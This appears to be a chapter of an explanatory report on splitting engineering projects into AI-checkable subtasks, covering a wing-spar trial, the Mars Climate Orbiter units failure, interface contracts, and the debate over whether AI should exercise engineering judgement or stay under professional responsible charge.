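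### Seventeen subtasks for a wing spar

Tan tried the framework on part of a wing spar, the main beam inside a wing. The part was aluminium, 2.4 metres long, fixed at one end and loaded at the other, with four holes and three stiffeners. The job was to model it, simulate it and compare the results with limits on stress and buckling. Tan divided this into 17 subtasks and settled all the acceptance rules before the AI wrote the program that draws the spar.

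| Arrangement | Subtasks | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic gate | 1 | Writing the program that draws the spar |
| Established tool | 6 | Making the mesh, running the simulation, comparing results with the limits |
| Human judgement on an AI draft | 4 | Choosing the dimensions, writing the acceptance criteria |
| Human judgement with AI advice | 6 | Choosing the loads, deciding whether the mesh is fine enough |

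Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the drawing program in about 40 seconds. The gate ran it, loaded the resulting geometry afresh and made 23 checks, including the position and radius of the holes. Lengths had to be correct to within a thousandth of a millimetre. The first version passed every check. If it had failed, the AI would have had two more attempts, working only from the original prompt and a list of the failed checks. If those had also failed, an engineer would have written a program and put it through the same gate.

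Tan tested the gate beforehand on 32 cases, including 15 faulty versions of a correct program. In one, a hole was a millimetre out of place. In another, the program moved a hole but still printed the right overall dimensions. The gate rejected all 15, which is good evidence that it catches these kinds of error, but nobody proved that it was sound.

The gate could be so strict because the specification already gave the position of every hole, stiffener and edge, so the AI only had to turn a finished design into a program. The AI had also suggested the dimensions, but no program could check whether they were sensible, so Tan had to approve them. The deterministic gate therefore covered one of the project's less consequential decisions.

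The stress results were harder to settle because they had not converged. The acceptance rule allowed a change of no more than 5% between the medium and fine meshes. At the highest load, the calculated stress in the flanges, the broad plates at the top and bottom of the beam, was 182.6 MPa on the medium mesh and 246.5 MPa on the fine mesh, a difference of 26% relative to the fine-mesh value. The stress in the stiffeners changed by 16%. Although the flange stress was well below the aluminium's yield stress of 469 MPa, the evaluation program did not pass any of the four stress criteria and referred them to human judgement. The buckling results had converged and passed, with a factor of at least 4.8 against the required 1.5.

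The rule was partly at fault because it excluded only one end of the beam. Tan had expected a misleading stress peak at the clamped end and had excluded the last 20 centimetres there, but the highest remaining stress was at the other end, where the load enters. In a later calculation that left out both ends, the flange stress changed by only 0.2%. This suggests that the problem is local, but Tan did not change the result to a pass. A better rule would have to be applied to a new run, because anyone who rewrites a criterion after seeing the result can choose one that the design meets.

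Human judgement also did not settle whether the spar was strong enough. Tan recorded the unresolved stresses as a limitation, left the design unchanged and postponed a better model to a later version. All 17 records were complete before the run, so a complete record shows that a check is ready to use, but the design may still fail it.

This was one run by one author, who approved the criteria and made all the human judgements. Nobody built or loaded a spar. Tan does not claim that the design is safe, that the AI would pass the gate reliably or that the method saves time.

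Tan reviewed 22 items from an earlier run of the same analysis, from April 2026, and none had all the evidence its arrangement required. Some checks that the original documents presented as formal or statistical verification were actually unrecorded human judgements. The engineering may still have been sound, but without records a later reader could not have established who had checked what.

### What no part owns

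A project can fail even if every subtask passes its check. The division works only if the whole requirement is met whenever every part meets its specification and people have properly judged everything the specifications leave out. Tan calls the duty to show this the coverage obligation. A proof can rarely show it, because someone has to compare the list of parts with a requirement in ordinary language. The risk grows when reviewers look only at what the programs do not check, because something goes unchecked if the programs' authors and the reviewers each assume that the other group covers it.

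A common tool for finding such gaps is a verification matrix, which lists every requirement next to its check. For the shelf bracket that AI agents redesigned from a photograph, it might begin like this:

| Requirement | Check |
|---|---|
| The steel does not bend permanently under 20 kg | Stress calculation |
| The tip drops no more than 2.5 mm | Simulation |
| The bracket has the right number of holes | Comparison with the photograph |
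| The screws hold in a plasterboard wall | None |

The last row reveals a gap only because somebody thought of plasterboard. A requirement that nobody has listed has no row, so the matrix looks complete without it. Trying the whole product in realistic conditions gives the best chance of finding such a requirement, which is why the V ends with validation.

Even a written requirement can go unchecked. In September 1999 NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter, a weather satellite, as it arrived at Mars. The spacecraft pointed itself with flywheels and occasionally fired small thrusters to slow them down. Each firing also pushed the spacecraft slightly off course. Software on the ground calculated the impulse (force multiplied by time) of each firing and put it in a file for the navigators.

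According to NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999), the interface specification required this file to be in newton-seconds, but the software wrote pound-seconds. One pound-second is 4.45 newton-seconds, so the navigators' program underestimated every push by that factor. The thrusters also fired 10 to 14 times more often than the navigators expected. The navigators had aimed to pass 226 km above Mars, but later calculations put the actual height at 57 km. The spacecraft was not expected to survive below 80 km.

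A simplified version in code shows why separate tests can miss such an error. The test firing has an impulse of 10 pound-seconds (44.5 newton-seconds), and the spacecraft's mass is 629 kg.

```python
# Each part passes its own test
assert impulse(test_firing) == 10                        # pound-seconds
assert velocity_change(44.5, mass=629) == approx(0.0707) # newton-seconds

# Connected, they give 0.0159 m/s instead of 0.0707 m/s
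velocity_change(impulse(test_firing), mass=629)
```

Each test seems reasonable to the person who wrote it. Finding the mistake requires testing the file against the interface specification or running a thruster firing with a known effect through both programs. NASA's *The Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap* (2009), a later safety bulletin, reports that neither the programmers nor the testers had used the interface specification properly, and that investigators found no evidence of complete end-to-end testing. After the loss, SpaceNews quoted an official who blamed NASA's failure to detect the error, not the error itself.

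An early check in flight might also have exposed the fault. The spacecraft's own software used the right units and sent its estimates of the velocity changes to Earth, where they could have been compared with the tracking data. But the navigators did not learn that the estimates existed until long after launch. They noticed signs of trouble within about a week of first using the ground files, in April 1999, and tried to resolve them by email instead of through the formal system for reporting problems.

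### Contracts between parts

When parts depend on how their neighbours behave, agreeing on units is not enough. Damera and colleagues describe a warehouse robot that has to reach a dock while staying at least 0.40 m from a worker who crosses its path. Its perception software reports where the worker is, and an AI-written controller sets the robot's speed and turning rate. The reported position is accurate only while the robot turns slowly, because faster turns misalign the camera image and the laser scan.

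If the controller's requirement mentions only the dock and the distance, the AI can meet it with a controller that turns the robot fast. The fast turn makes the perception software report the wrong position, and the robot may come too close. The perception software still meets its own requirement, which is to be accurate during slow turns. Tests will not reveal the problem if they replace the perception software with a simple stand-in that always gives the right position.

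A contract makes such dependencies explicit. It consists of an assumption about a part's surroundings and a guarantee of what the part will do while the assumption holds, much like the preconditions and postconditions in Dafny. Suppose the whole system has assumption A and guarantee G, and the existing parts have assumption Aₙ and guarantee Gₙ. The contract for the missing part is then:

- it may assume A and Gₙ;
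- it must guarantee G and Aₙ.

The new controller can rely on its neighbours' guarantees, but it must meet the conditions those guarantees depend on, which here adds a limit on the turning rate. Damera and colleagues compute the controller's contract, which they call the quotient, from a model of the system. The quotient is the least restrictive contract that still ensures the whole system meets its requirement, so it leaves the AI as much freedom as possible. When a neighbour's contract changes, the computer can recompute the quotient.

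The guarantees of neighbouring parts also have tolerances, and the controller must allow for them. In an invented example, the worker's reported position can be off by 0.05 m and 0.2 seconds out of date, and the robot and the worker can approach each other at up to 1.5 m/s. The true gap could then be up to 0.35 m smaller than the reported one, so the controller has to keep a reported gap of at least 0.75 m to guarantee a true gap of at least 0.40 m.

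This partly fills a gap in Tan's framework, which records what each subtask assumes about its inputs but leaves checking whether earlier subtasks meet those assumptions to future work. The calculation still depends on what engineers have written down. If perception also fails in poor light and its contract omits this, the controller's contract will omit it too.

Integration tests are therefore still needed to find failures that stand-ins hide. They connect the real parts, usually a few at a time. Microsoft's *Only believe what you can validate* (2026), an engineer's guide to checking AI output, describes a typical sequence for code: tests of single units, tests with neighbouring systems, comparisons on realistic data, and end-to-end tests of the most important functions. The later checks generally take more work to build, which tempts teams to stop early.

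### Where to make the cuts

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) recommends "contract-first decomposition" for deciding how small the parts should be. As *DelegateEval* (2026) summarises it, whoever divides the work keeps splitting any subtask that is too subjective or complex to verify, until a test, a proof or some other method can show that each piece is complete.

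This rule is useful but has two limits. First, splitting some requirements does not make them easier to check. For example, whether a bridge suits its valley is a matter of judgement, however many parts the bridge has. Second, every division creates interfaces between parts. Five parts can form 10 pairs and 20 parts can form 190, and any pair that interacts needs an agreed interface and a test. Past some point, dividing the project further makes the whole harder to check, even though the individual parts become easier.

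A project is best divided where little passes between the two parts and the agreement about what passes rarely changes. In the spar project, the drawing program sent the meshing tool one geometry file, and the tool accepted only files that had passed the gate. Two agents editing the same code have no such boundary, and in the experiments on shared code their halves often did not fit together. An interface that keeps changing also adds work. Under Tan's rules, a change to a specification creates a new version, and the team has to re-evaluate every gate that depends on that specification.

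Building and running the check should take much less effort than doing the work. Tan had to write 17 geometric conditions and test the gate on 32 cases before accepting a program that took the AI 40 seconds to write. That much effort isn't worthwhile for a single spar but could be for hundreds of similar ones.

An expert's check is more useful when the expert reviews a list of specific rules instead of a long description. In the Microsoft guide, an AI agent took five minutes to write a 2,500-word description of an old business program, and the customer's experts glanced at it and thought it looked good. The guide recommends giving an expert the list of business rules that the agent extracted and asking them to mark each one as confirmed or corrected. This takes the expert the same time but gives colleagues a result they can act on. The list does not show which rules the agent missed, so someone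 also has to compare it with the program.

If a check wrongly accepts a part, the damage should stay within that part or at least be reversible. Tomašev and colleagues contrast drafting an email, which a person can still correct, with sending it or deleting a database. It therefore makes sense to divide the work just before any step that nobody can undo, and to check more strictly there. *Generative AI in Systems Engineering* (Otten, Reis and colleagues, 2026) rates each use of AI by how independently the AI acts and how much harm a mistake could do. Help with documentation needs only ordinary quality procedures, while an AI that sets safety-critical controls on its own needs extensive validation and a fallback. Engineers can use these ratings to judge how much checking a subtask needs, and Tan's questions to establish whether a suitable check exists.

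Finally, each part and each interface needs a named owner. When investigators asked who was in charge of the Mars Polar Lander, the sister mission of the Mars Climate Orbiter, people hesitated. NASA's board recommended appointing one manager for the whole mission and having the people who use ground software approve that software. For the orbiter, this approval step would have let the navigators reject a file in the wrong units.

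Ownership is easier to lose when AI agents pass work along a chain. Tomašev and colleagues warn that each agent may carry out its instructions without asking whether they still serve the original purpose. The owner of an interface needs authority over the parts on both sides, like the safety lead in the sepsis experiment, or at least the power to stop a release until those parts match.

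## Should AI be confined to checkable pieces or take over engineering judgement?

Even the most carefully divided project includes decisions that no agreed calculation or rule can settle. Someone has to choose the loads a structure must carry, judge whether a simulation is adequate and decide how much risk to accept. Engineers call this engineering judgement, and people disagree about whether AI should exercise it.

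### Three positions

One view is that AI should do only work whose results people can check. Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, accepts unreliable AI answers "if it's far easier to verify a solution than to generate it". Cunha, Nataraj and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Mechanical Engineering*, instead reserve judgement for engineers. Their article, which grew out of a round table at a Brazilian engineering congress, urges engineers to view AI "not as a substitute for engineering judgment, but as a powerful tool". If someone found an easy way to check engineering judgement, Cook's rule would let AI exercise it, but Cunha and colleagues' rule would not.

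Others would let AI decide more as evidence of its reliability builds up. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, takes a cautious official version of this position. In a paper for Asia-Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) distinguishes AI that assists people, AI that acts under human oversight, and AI that operates with "limited or no real-time human end-user intervention". It wants regulators to admit such systems on "evidence proportionate to their safety and operational impact". In June, EASA (2026) released draft guidance that extends to operations with no human user present. However, EASA calls its approach human-centred, and the three levels describe AI used in aviation operations, not AI that designs aircraft.

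The remaining option is to decide AI's role separately for each subtask, as Tan does with five arrangements that range from an automatic gate to no AI. EASA takes a similar approach to the AI tools that aviation companies use, on the principle that "the assurance effort should be commensurate with the safety risk". *AI as Consumer and Participant* (Ji, 2026) argues that engineering methods should specify, at each point where AI takes part, what the project's records must contain and what makes an AI contribution valid.

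### What AI can do and what it may decide

Arguments about these positions often run together two claims: what AI is able to do, and what people should allow it to decide.

Wei proposes a "verifier's law" about AI's ability, under which the ease of training AI to do a task is "proportional to how verifiable the task is". Wei lists five properties that make a task easy to train on, and the table applies them to two engineering tasks.

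| Property | Find the lightest beam that stays within a stress limit | Choose the flood level a bridge must clear |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone agrees what a good answer is | Yes | No, since taxpayers and residents may want different levels |
| A check takes seconds | Yes, with a simple simulation | No, the river may take decades to show |
| Many answers can go through the check at once | Yes | No, each bridge has one history |
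| The check tracks quality closely | Yes, if the simulation is accurate | No, a dry decade proves little |
| Answers can be ranked | Yes, by weight | Only after someone has weighed cost against risk |

The AI researcher Karpathy makes a similar prediction in *Verifiability*. He argues that AI becomes very good at whatever it can practise, and that it can practise only tasks it can restart, attempt many times and be scored on automatically, such as mathematics and code. It improves more slowly at tasks that combine knowledge of the world, context and common sense, because it has to learn them by generalising from other training or by imitation.

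Neither prediction determines what AI should be permitted to do. People can sensibly use a model that is often wrong if a check catches its mistakes, and they can refuse to let a very accurate one decide how much danger a town should accept. AI's present failures therefore don't justify confining it to checkable pieces for ever, nor does its progress alone refute the case for doing so.

One of Ji's examples shows ability and authority coming apart. Ji gave Claude a short description of a car's braking requirement, taken from the official specification of SysML v2, a language for describing engineered systems. The car had to stop from 100 km/h within 10 m on a road in poor condition. Ji asked where the 10 m came from and whether it was consistent with the road. Claude answered that the description gave no source for the figure, and that such a stop needs a deceleration of about 3.9 g, which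 is more than tyres can grip on any surface. The distance needed is

d = v² / (2μg)

where v is the speed, μ is the friction coefficient between tyre and road, and g is the acceleration due to gravity. With μ at 0.4, a plausible value for a wet road, the car needs about 98 m. Asked to write a requirement for the brakes, Claude produced one and warned that no brakes could meet it.

An experienced engineer would have raised the same objection. But Claude had to supply all the reasoning from its training, because the record did not show whether 10 m was a verified figure or a placeholder. Ji points out that another model, or another prompt, could produce different reasoning, and nothing in the record would show which was right. Someone with authority over the requirement still has to decide the number.

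### Is checking cheaper than doing?

The case for confinement assumes that people can check AI's work with much less effort than doing it themselves. Wei gives examples where they can't. Checking every statement in an essay can take longer than writing it. Anyone can recommend a diet of bison and broccoli in one sentence, but it would take years to learn whether the diet benefits the general population. According to an article from O'Reilly, a technology publisher, an AI-written biography of the software developer Tim Bray contained many subtle errors that nobody but him would have detected, and some of its cited sources did not support the text.

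John Wentworth, in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, argues that people assume checking is easier than generating because they think of a biased selection of examples, such as solving equations or guessing passwords. These problems belong to NP, which is roughly the class of problems whose answers are easy to check. Wentworth's counterexample is writing a program that halts, meaning that it eventually stops. Writing one is trivial, but no method can tell for every possible program whether it halts.

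Several commenters on the post replied that a customer does not have to accept every possible program. Someone who asks for a program that halts and receives a baffling one can ask for one that obviously halts, or demand a proof and reject any that is too hard to follow. Another commenter illustrated the benefit with numbers that have exactly two prime factors, which can be made by multiplying two primes. Someone who receives only a large product may be unable to confirm that it has this property. If the two primes come with it, they can check it by multiplying them and testing whether each is prime.

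Engineers already restrict what they accept to keep checking manageable. A commenter notes that most websites don't let users enter raw HTML, the code web pages are written in, because it is hard to tell whether a given piece is harmless. They accept a simpler format instead. A structural team could similarly insist that AI propose only structures that standard methods can analyse. The team would then have to reject an unusual design that nobody can check, even if it is better than the others.

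Wentworth also objects that many checks have to rule out every possible fault, and restricting the form of the output does not remove this problem. Wei writes that any layperson can quickly verify whether a website like Instagram works. A layperson can confirm that the photos appear, but not that private messages are safe from attackers. Wentworth thinks writing secure software is easier than verifying that software is secure, and that reviewing a scientific paper seems easy only because nobody expects the reviewer to catch every problem.

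In reply, a commenter argued that delegation needs only a "meaningful probability of being caught", and that AI can help to raise that probability. A security hole may be very hard to find, but once an AI system claims to have found one, people can confirm the claim by carrying out the attack. Another commenter objected that reporting and repairing a series of faults never provides assurance that none remain.

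Both are right, but about different claims. One simulation can test a critic's claim that a certain combination of wind and traffic overloads a bridge, but no single simulation can show that every combination is safe. A meaningful chance of catching faults may be enough for a report that someone can correct later, but it is a poor standard for a bridge that people will use for decades.

The premise is therefore true of many tasks, but partly because people choose the tasks for which it is true. It supports giving those tasks to AI, but not the conclusion that they make up most of engineering or include its most consequential decisions. On Tan's wing spar, the only subtask with a fully automatic gate was drawing a beam whose dimensions a person had already approved.

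### Does judgement need a specification?

Another argument for confinement is that nobody can write down exactly what good judgement is. This would rule out handing judgement to conventional software, which in Karpathy's words "easily automates what you can specify". AI does not depend on a specification in the same way. The agents that redesigned the shelf bracket were not told what the shelf would carry, so they assumed 20 kg, which is a reasonable guess. But without a specification of good judgement, an automatic check cannot tell a reasonable guess from a poor one.

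Keles, in an essay on verification, asks whether two people would write exactly the same tests for a system they both know, and concludes that what a machine checks depends on who chose the checks. Confining AI to checkable work therefore still relies on people's judgement in choosing the checks, and they may choose badly.

Supporters of a larger role for AI can reply that human judgement has no specification either and that people trust it because of its record, but the record is only part of the reason. Suppose an engineer has designed 40 bridges and none has failed. By the formula for error-free audits, that record is compatible with a failure rate of up to 7%, which no client would accept. Clients trust the engineer mainly because of education, examinations, years of supervised work, design codes that incorporate lessons from past failures, and colleagues who challenge the engineer's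 decisions.

AI can meet some of these conditions, since it can sit examinations, follow codes and answer questions about its choices. But copies of one model may all neglect the same load, whereas different engineers make somewhat different mistakes. Studies of model judges found that even models from different companies often share errors. If a widely used model misunderstands how ice builds up on cables, the mistake could affect most of the bridges designed that year, rather than only one engineer's bridges.

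Some judgements should not be handed over to AI, however accurate its record. An AI system might predict perfectly that making the bridge a metre higher would cost $1.5 million and halve the chance of flooding, but that doesn't determine whether the county should spend the money. The people who will pay for the bridge and live beside it have a claim to make that choice, usually through an elected body or a public agency. Engineers have no special right to make it for them either, so this argument supports limits on engineers as well as AI.

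### Who answers for the result?

US states license professional engineers, who sign and seal the documents they take responsibility for. Engineers may seal only work over which they had "responsible charge". *Responsible Charge*, a position statement from the National Society of Professional Engineers, cites a model law that defines the term as direct control and personal supervision. The society adds that the engineer must be active from conception to completion, and that reviewing documents after someone else prepares them is not enough.

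Under NSPE's definition, an engineer who receives a finished AI design and checks it flawlessly has still not been in responsible charge, because they took no part in developing it. Automatic checking, by contrast, tests a result regardless of where it came from. Requiring the engineer to take part preserves knowledge of which alternatives the designer rejected and why, which a final check can't recover.

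NSPE's ethics board applied the idea to a case in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice*. An environmental engineer whose mentor had retired used AI to draft a technical report and prepare designs for groundwater infrastructure. The engineer checked the report thoroughly against journal articles but gave the designs only a cursory review. The client then found that the designs had misaligned dimensions and lacked safety features that local regulations required.

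The board decided that using AI for the designs was not unethical in itself, but that the engineer had failed to maintain responsible charge. It judged the work on the report partly ethical because the checking was good, but the engineer had put the client's information into an open AI system without permission and left out required citations. The board found no general duty to tell the client about the AI unless the contract required it, but encouraged engineers to consider doing so when AI plays a significant role.

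A program could have compared the dimensions in the designs, and a checklist of the regulations could have revealed the missing features. The case shows how much harm comes from skipping available checks. Because the faults were not subtle failures, it offers little evidence about how well AI exercises judgement.

The board also quoted its earlier opinion that technology must never replace engineering judgement. That opinion concerned a CD-ROM advertised as letting engineers with no highway experience design a highway by pointing and clicking. The rule predates today's AI, so it can't have been based on an assessment of what that AI can do. It is a rule about who should decide, and its supporters would have to defend it on those grounds if AI judgement became better than theirs.

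Recent guidance differs in how much it requires of engineers. The Texas Board of Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors treats AI like any other software, which licensees may use if they review its work and take responsibility for what they seal. Idaho Board of Professional Engineers and Professional Land Surveyors' *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying* (2026) is a statement from NCEES, the national council of licensing boards, that the Idaho board sent to its licensees in January 2026. It calls for independent checks of AI output and describes AI as "a tool to assist, not replace, professional judgment". The board noted that the statement was not part of Idaho law. The Royal Institution of Chartered Surveyors has its own professional standard, which was due to take effect for all members on 9 March 2026, according to Sensors and Systems' *RICS releases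 first global standard for responsible use of AI in surveying* (2025).

The North Carolina Board of Examiners for Engineers and Surveyors goes further. In guidelines on AI approved in July 2025, it requires a licensee to be "capable of reproducing the output independently from any AI program" and tells engineers not to use AI on projects for which they lack established competence. Taken literally, these rules let engineers use AI to save time but not to extend what they can do. An engineer could still accept an AI-generated layout that conventional software can reproduce, but not one that only the AI could have found.

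European aviation guidance would allow more use of work that no person has checked. EASA would treat AI tools much as DO-330 treats other software tools. People could rely on unverified output in safety-related work if the tool was qualified to a level that matched the risk. Evidence about the tool can then partly replace the engineer's understanding of each result.

The usual reply to the argument from responsibility is that signing off on a bridge without understanding the design does not make it any stronger, even if the injured know whom to sue when it fails. This concern is realistic, since reviewers at the company that doubled its output approved about half of all pull requests without comment. EASA agrees that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough, and asks whether the role expected of that person is realistic in both normal and abnormal conditions.

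But this reply works only against a rule that requires nothing more than a signature. NSPE and North Carolina already require the engineer to understand the design. That requirement creates a practical problem, because an engineer who must follow each design from start to finish can supervise only a few at a time, however quickly AI produces them.

Responsibility could also extend to the people who make the tools. In a separate position statement, NSPE argues that anyone who designs, develops, deploys or oversees AI with a direct impact on public safety should meet the same standards as licensed engineers. Such a rule might improve the tools. But the developers of a general model know nothing about a particular bridge, so somebody closer to the project would still have to take responsibility for the loads.

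### The case for letting AI decide

Supporters of a larger role for AI can point to its rapid progress. Karpathy expects AI to automate everything eventually, even though his emphasis on verification might seem to favour confining it to checkable pieces. Dubach writes in *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook* that Karpathy thinks verifiability mainly determines the order in which tasks are automated.

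According to the same account, Karpathy said that models do very well in areas covered by their reinforcement learning and struggle outside them, so users partly depend on what AI companies choose to include. Dubach cites the jump in chess ability from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 as an example. A model can therefore become far better at mathematics without becoming much better at deciding which loads a bridge will face.

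Direct evidence on engineering judgement is scarce. The floating wind foundation that won Approval in Principle is impressive, but people set its fixed limits, and the society's experts asked for further analysis before approving it. On the PLE benchmark of engineering tasks, the best model often broke essential constraints stated in the task. Recognising unstated constraints is probably harder, and far fewer tests measure it.

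A different argument is that human checking costs too much. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), Catalini, Hui and Wu argue that the cost of automating a task falls very quickly, while the cost of verifying the result falls slowly because it depends on people's time and experience. The gap between what AI can do and what people can afford to check therefore widens.

Suppose an engineer takes 40 hours to produce a design and another 10 to check it. If AI produced the design instantly, the engineer would spend 10 hours on each design instead of 50, and so could complete at most five times as many. To complete more, the firm would have to make checking faster or skip some of it.

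A firm can profit from skipping a check even when skipping it does more harm than good overall. At $100 an hour, a ten-hour check costs $1,000. Suppose it prevents a serious failure in one design out of 1,000, and each failure would cause $5 million of damage. The check then prevents an average of $5,000 of damage per design. But if the firm would have to pay only a tenth of the damage, the check is worth only $500 to the firm, which saves money by skipping it.

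Catalini and colleagues warn about this incentive. They argue for expanding people's capacity to verify as AI spreads, and for institutions that insure results. Their analysis explains why AI may take over judgement, but doesn't show that it should. Flat revert rates under lighter review suggest that software firms can sometimes drop human checks without visible harm, but engineers can't undo a finished bridge the way programmers can revert a code change.

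A record that would justify giving AI authority is hard to build. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one design in 10,000 fails, an auditor needs about 30,000 designs without a failure. The structures also have to stand for years before their survival is strong evidence. By then the company that made the model will have replaced it many times, and a new version may perform differently. A one-off design, such as an unusually long bridge, has no similar cases to count.

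Engineers have little evidence of this kind about their own designs, so they compensate with safety factors, load tests and design codes. They can apply the same protections to AI-generated designs. These help most when the uncertainty is about the structure's strength. A load test can show that a bridge carries 40 tonnes, but not that 40 tonnes was the right load to design for, which is a matter of judgement.

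Other decisions produce a usable record much sooner. If a factory lets AI schedule maintenance for 5,000 similar pumps, its managers will know within months whether breakdowns have become more common. The argument for trusting AI on its record is fairly strong where cases are numerous, outcomes arrive quickly and a single mistake does limited damage, but many of the judgements people worry about most have none of these features.

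### What happens to the people who judge

Every position except complete substitution needs people with good judgement, so it matters whether working with AI weakens that judgement. Airport Industry-News' *EASA releases research survey on AI ethics in aviation* reports that many professionals surveyed feared human abilities would degrade if AI took over tasks. The survey recorded opinions, so it can't show that abilities have degraded.

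A randomised experiment gives better evidence about learning. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin asked 52 programmers, most of them early in their careers, to complete tasks with a Python library they did not know. Half could use an AI assistant. The AI group averaged 50% on a quiz taken without AI straight afterwards, and the other group averaged 67%. The AI group finished the tasks slightly sooner, but the difference could have been due to chance.

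People who asked the assistant to explain concepts did better on the quiz than those who had it write the code. However, participants chose their own approach, so those who asked for explanations may have been more interested in learning. The experiment covered a single session with people who were learning a skill, so it does not show whether experienced engineers lose judgement they already have, or whether beginners would catch up over several years.

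Confining AI to checkable pieces creates a problem, as does letting it take over engineering judgement. Engineers acquire judgement partly through routine work. Someone who has calculated the stresses in 50 brackets has a sense of which numbers look wrong, and can therefore question a load that has passed every program's checks. If AI does the checkable calculations, junior engineers lose the practice that prepared their seniors to make decisions that can't be checked.

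Catalini and colleagues expect the decline of apprenticeship to undermine human oversight in this way. In Cunha and colleagues' article, the engineer Américo Scotti asks "who will provide the knowledge for the intelligence in the medium and long term?" North Carolina's rule that engineers must be able to reproduce AI output makes more sense as a way to keep people able to check future designs. It looks inefficient if its only purpose is to check the current one. A firm could get some of the same benefit at lower cost by having junior engineers do a share of the calculations before they see the AI's answer.

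### Choosing a flood level for a bridge

Imagine that a county is replacing a road bridge and wants the new one to last 75 years. Its engineers have to choose how high a flood the deck should clear. They describe floods by how rare they are, so that a 100-year flood is one that the river has a 1% chance of reaching or exceeding in any year. If years are independent, the chance that the river reaches the T-year level at least once in 75 years is

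1 − (1 − 1/T)^75

| Level the deck clears | Chance in any year | Chance in 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| 50-year flood | 2% | 78% |
| 100-year flood | 1% | 53% |
| 200-year flood | 0.5% | 31% |
| 500-year flood | 0.2% | 14% |

A computer can check this table instantly, but it can't as easily check the height of the 100-year flood. Suppose the county has 60 years of measurements, and two standard statistical curves fit them about equally well. One puts the 100-year level at 6.1 m and the other at 6.6 m. New housing upstream may also send rain into the river faster than before. If that doubles the frequency of high floods, the chance that a flood exceeds the old 100-year level during the bridge's life rises from 53% to 78%.

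Even with perfect predictions, the county would have to decide what protection is worth. Suppose raising the deck from the 100-year to the 200-year level costs $1.5 million. Over 75 years, the expected number of floods that reach the deck falls from 0.75 to 0.375. Ignoring interest, the extra height pays for itself if each such flood would cost more than $4 million. Repairs alone might cost $3 million, which favours the lower bridge. But if the bridge is the only route to a hospital, the county may put a much higher price on losing it.

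The calculation also omits the effect on houses upstream. A higher deck needs higher approach roads, and the embankments under them could hold back water and flood those houses, even if the design meets every requirement for the bridge.

The three positions would divide the work roughly as follows.

| Decision | Keep AI to checkable work | Trust AI on its record | Decide subtask by subtask |
|---|---|---|---|
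| Calculate flood levels from a chosen curve | AI, with an independent recalculation | AI | Established software |
| Choose the curve and allow for new housing | Engineer | AI, once tests on past floods support it | AI proposes, engineer decides until such tests exist |
| Draw the bridge at the chosen height | AI, with a geometry check | AI | AI, with a geometry check |
| Look for effects nobody has listed | Engineer | AI | Both, with a simulation of each suspected effect |
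| Decide how much risk to accept | County, advised by the engineer | AI, within limits the county sets | County, with options prepared by AI and the engineer |

AI could build a track record in choosing the curve without waiting 75 years. The county, or more realistically a national agency, could take 400 rivers with long records, give the AI only the earlier measurements, and ask it for the 100-year level at each. If the next 30 years of measurements are available for every river, that gives 12,000 river-years to check the estimates against. If the estimates are good, the river should have reached the predicted level in about 120 of those river-years. If it did so in 240, the AI's levels would be too low.

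Neighbouring rivers often flood in the same storm, so this evidence is weaker than the number suggests. The AI may also have learned about the later floods during training, which would make its estimates look better than they are. Even so, few engineers have had their estimates tested this thoroughly. If an AI had done clearly better on such a test, an engineer who still insisted on choosing the curve would need a reason specific to this river, such as the new housing.

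No comparable test exists for how much risk to accept, because we can't learn from past floods what the county should have been willing to pay. An AI that made this decision would apply preferences from its training or its instructions. If the county wrote those instructions, it has already made part of the decision, and would do better to make that decision openly, knowing the costs and probabilities.

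Even the most cautious position seems compatible with giving AI a part in judgement, such as helping to search for unlisted effects. If an AI system suggests that the embankments could flood the houses, the engineer can test that one claim with a simulation, and a false alarm takes a few hours to rule out. The engineer still has to search independently, because there may be problems the AI didn't report.
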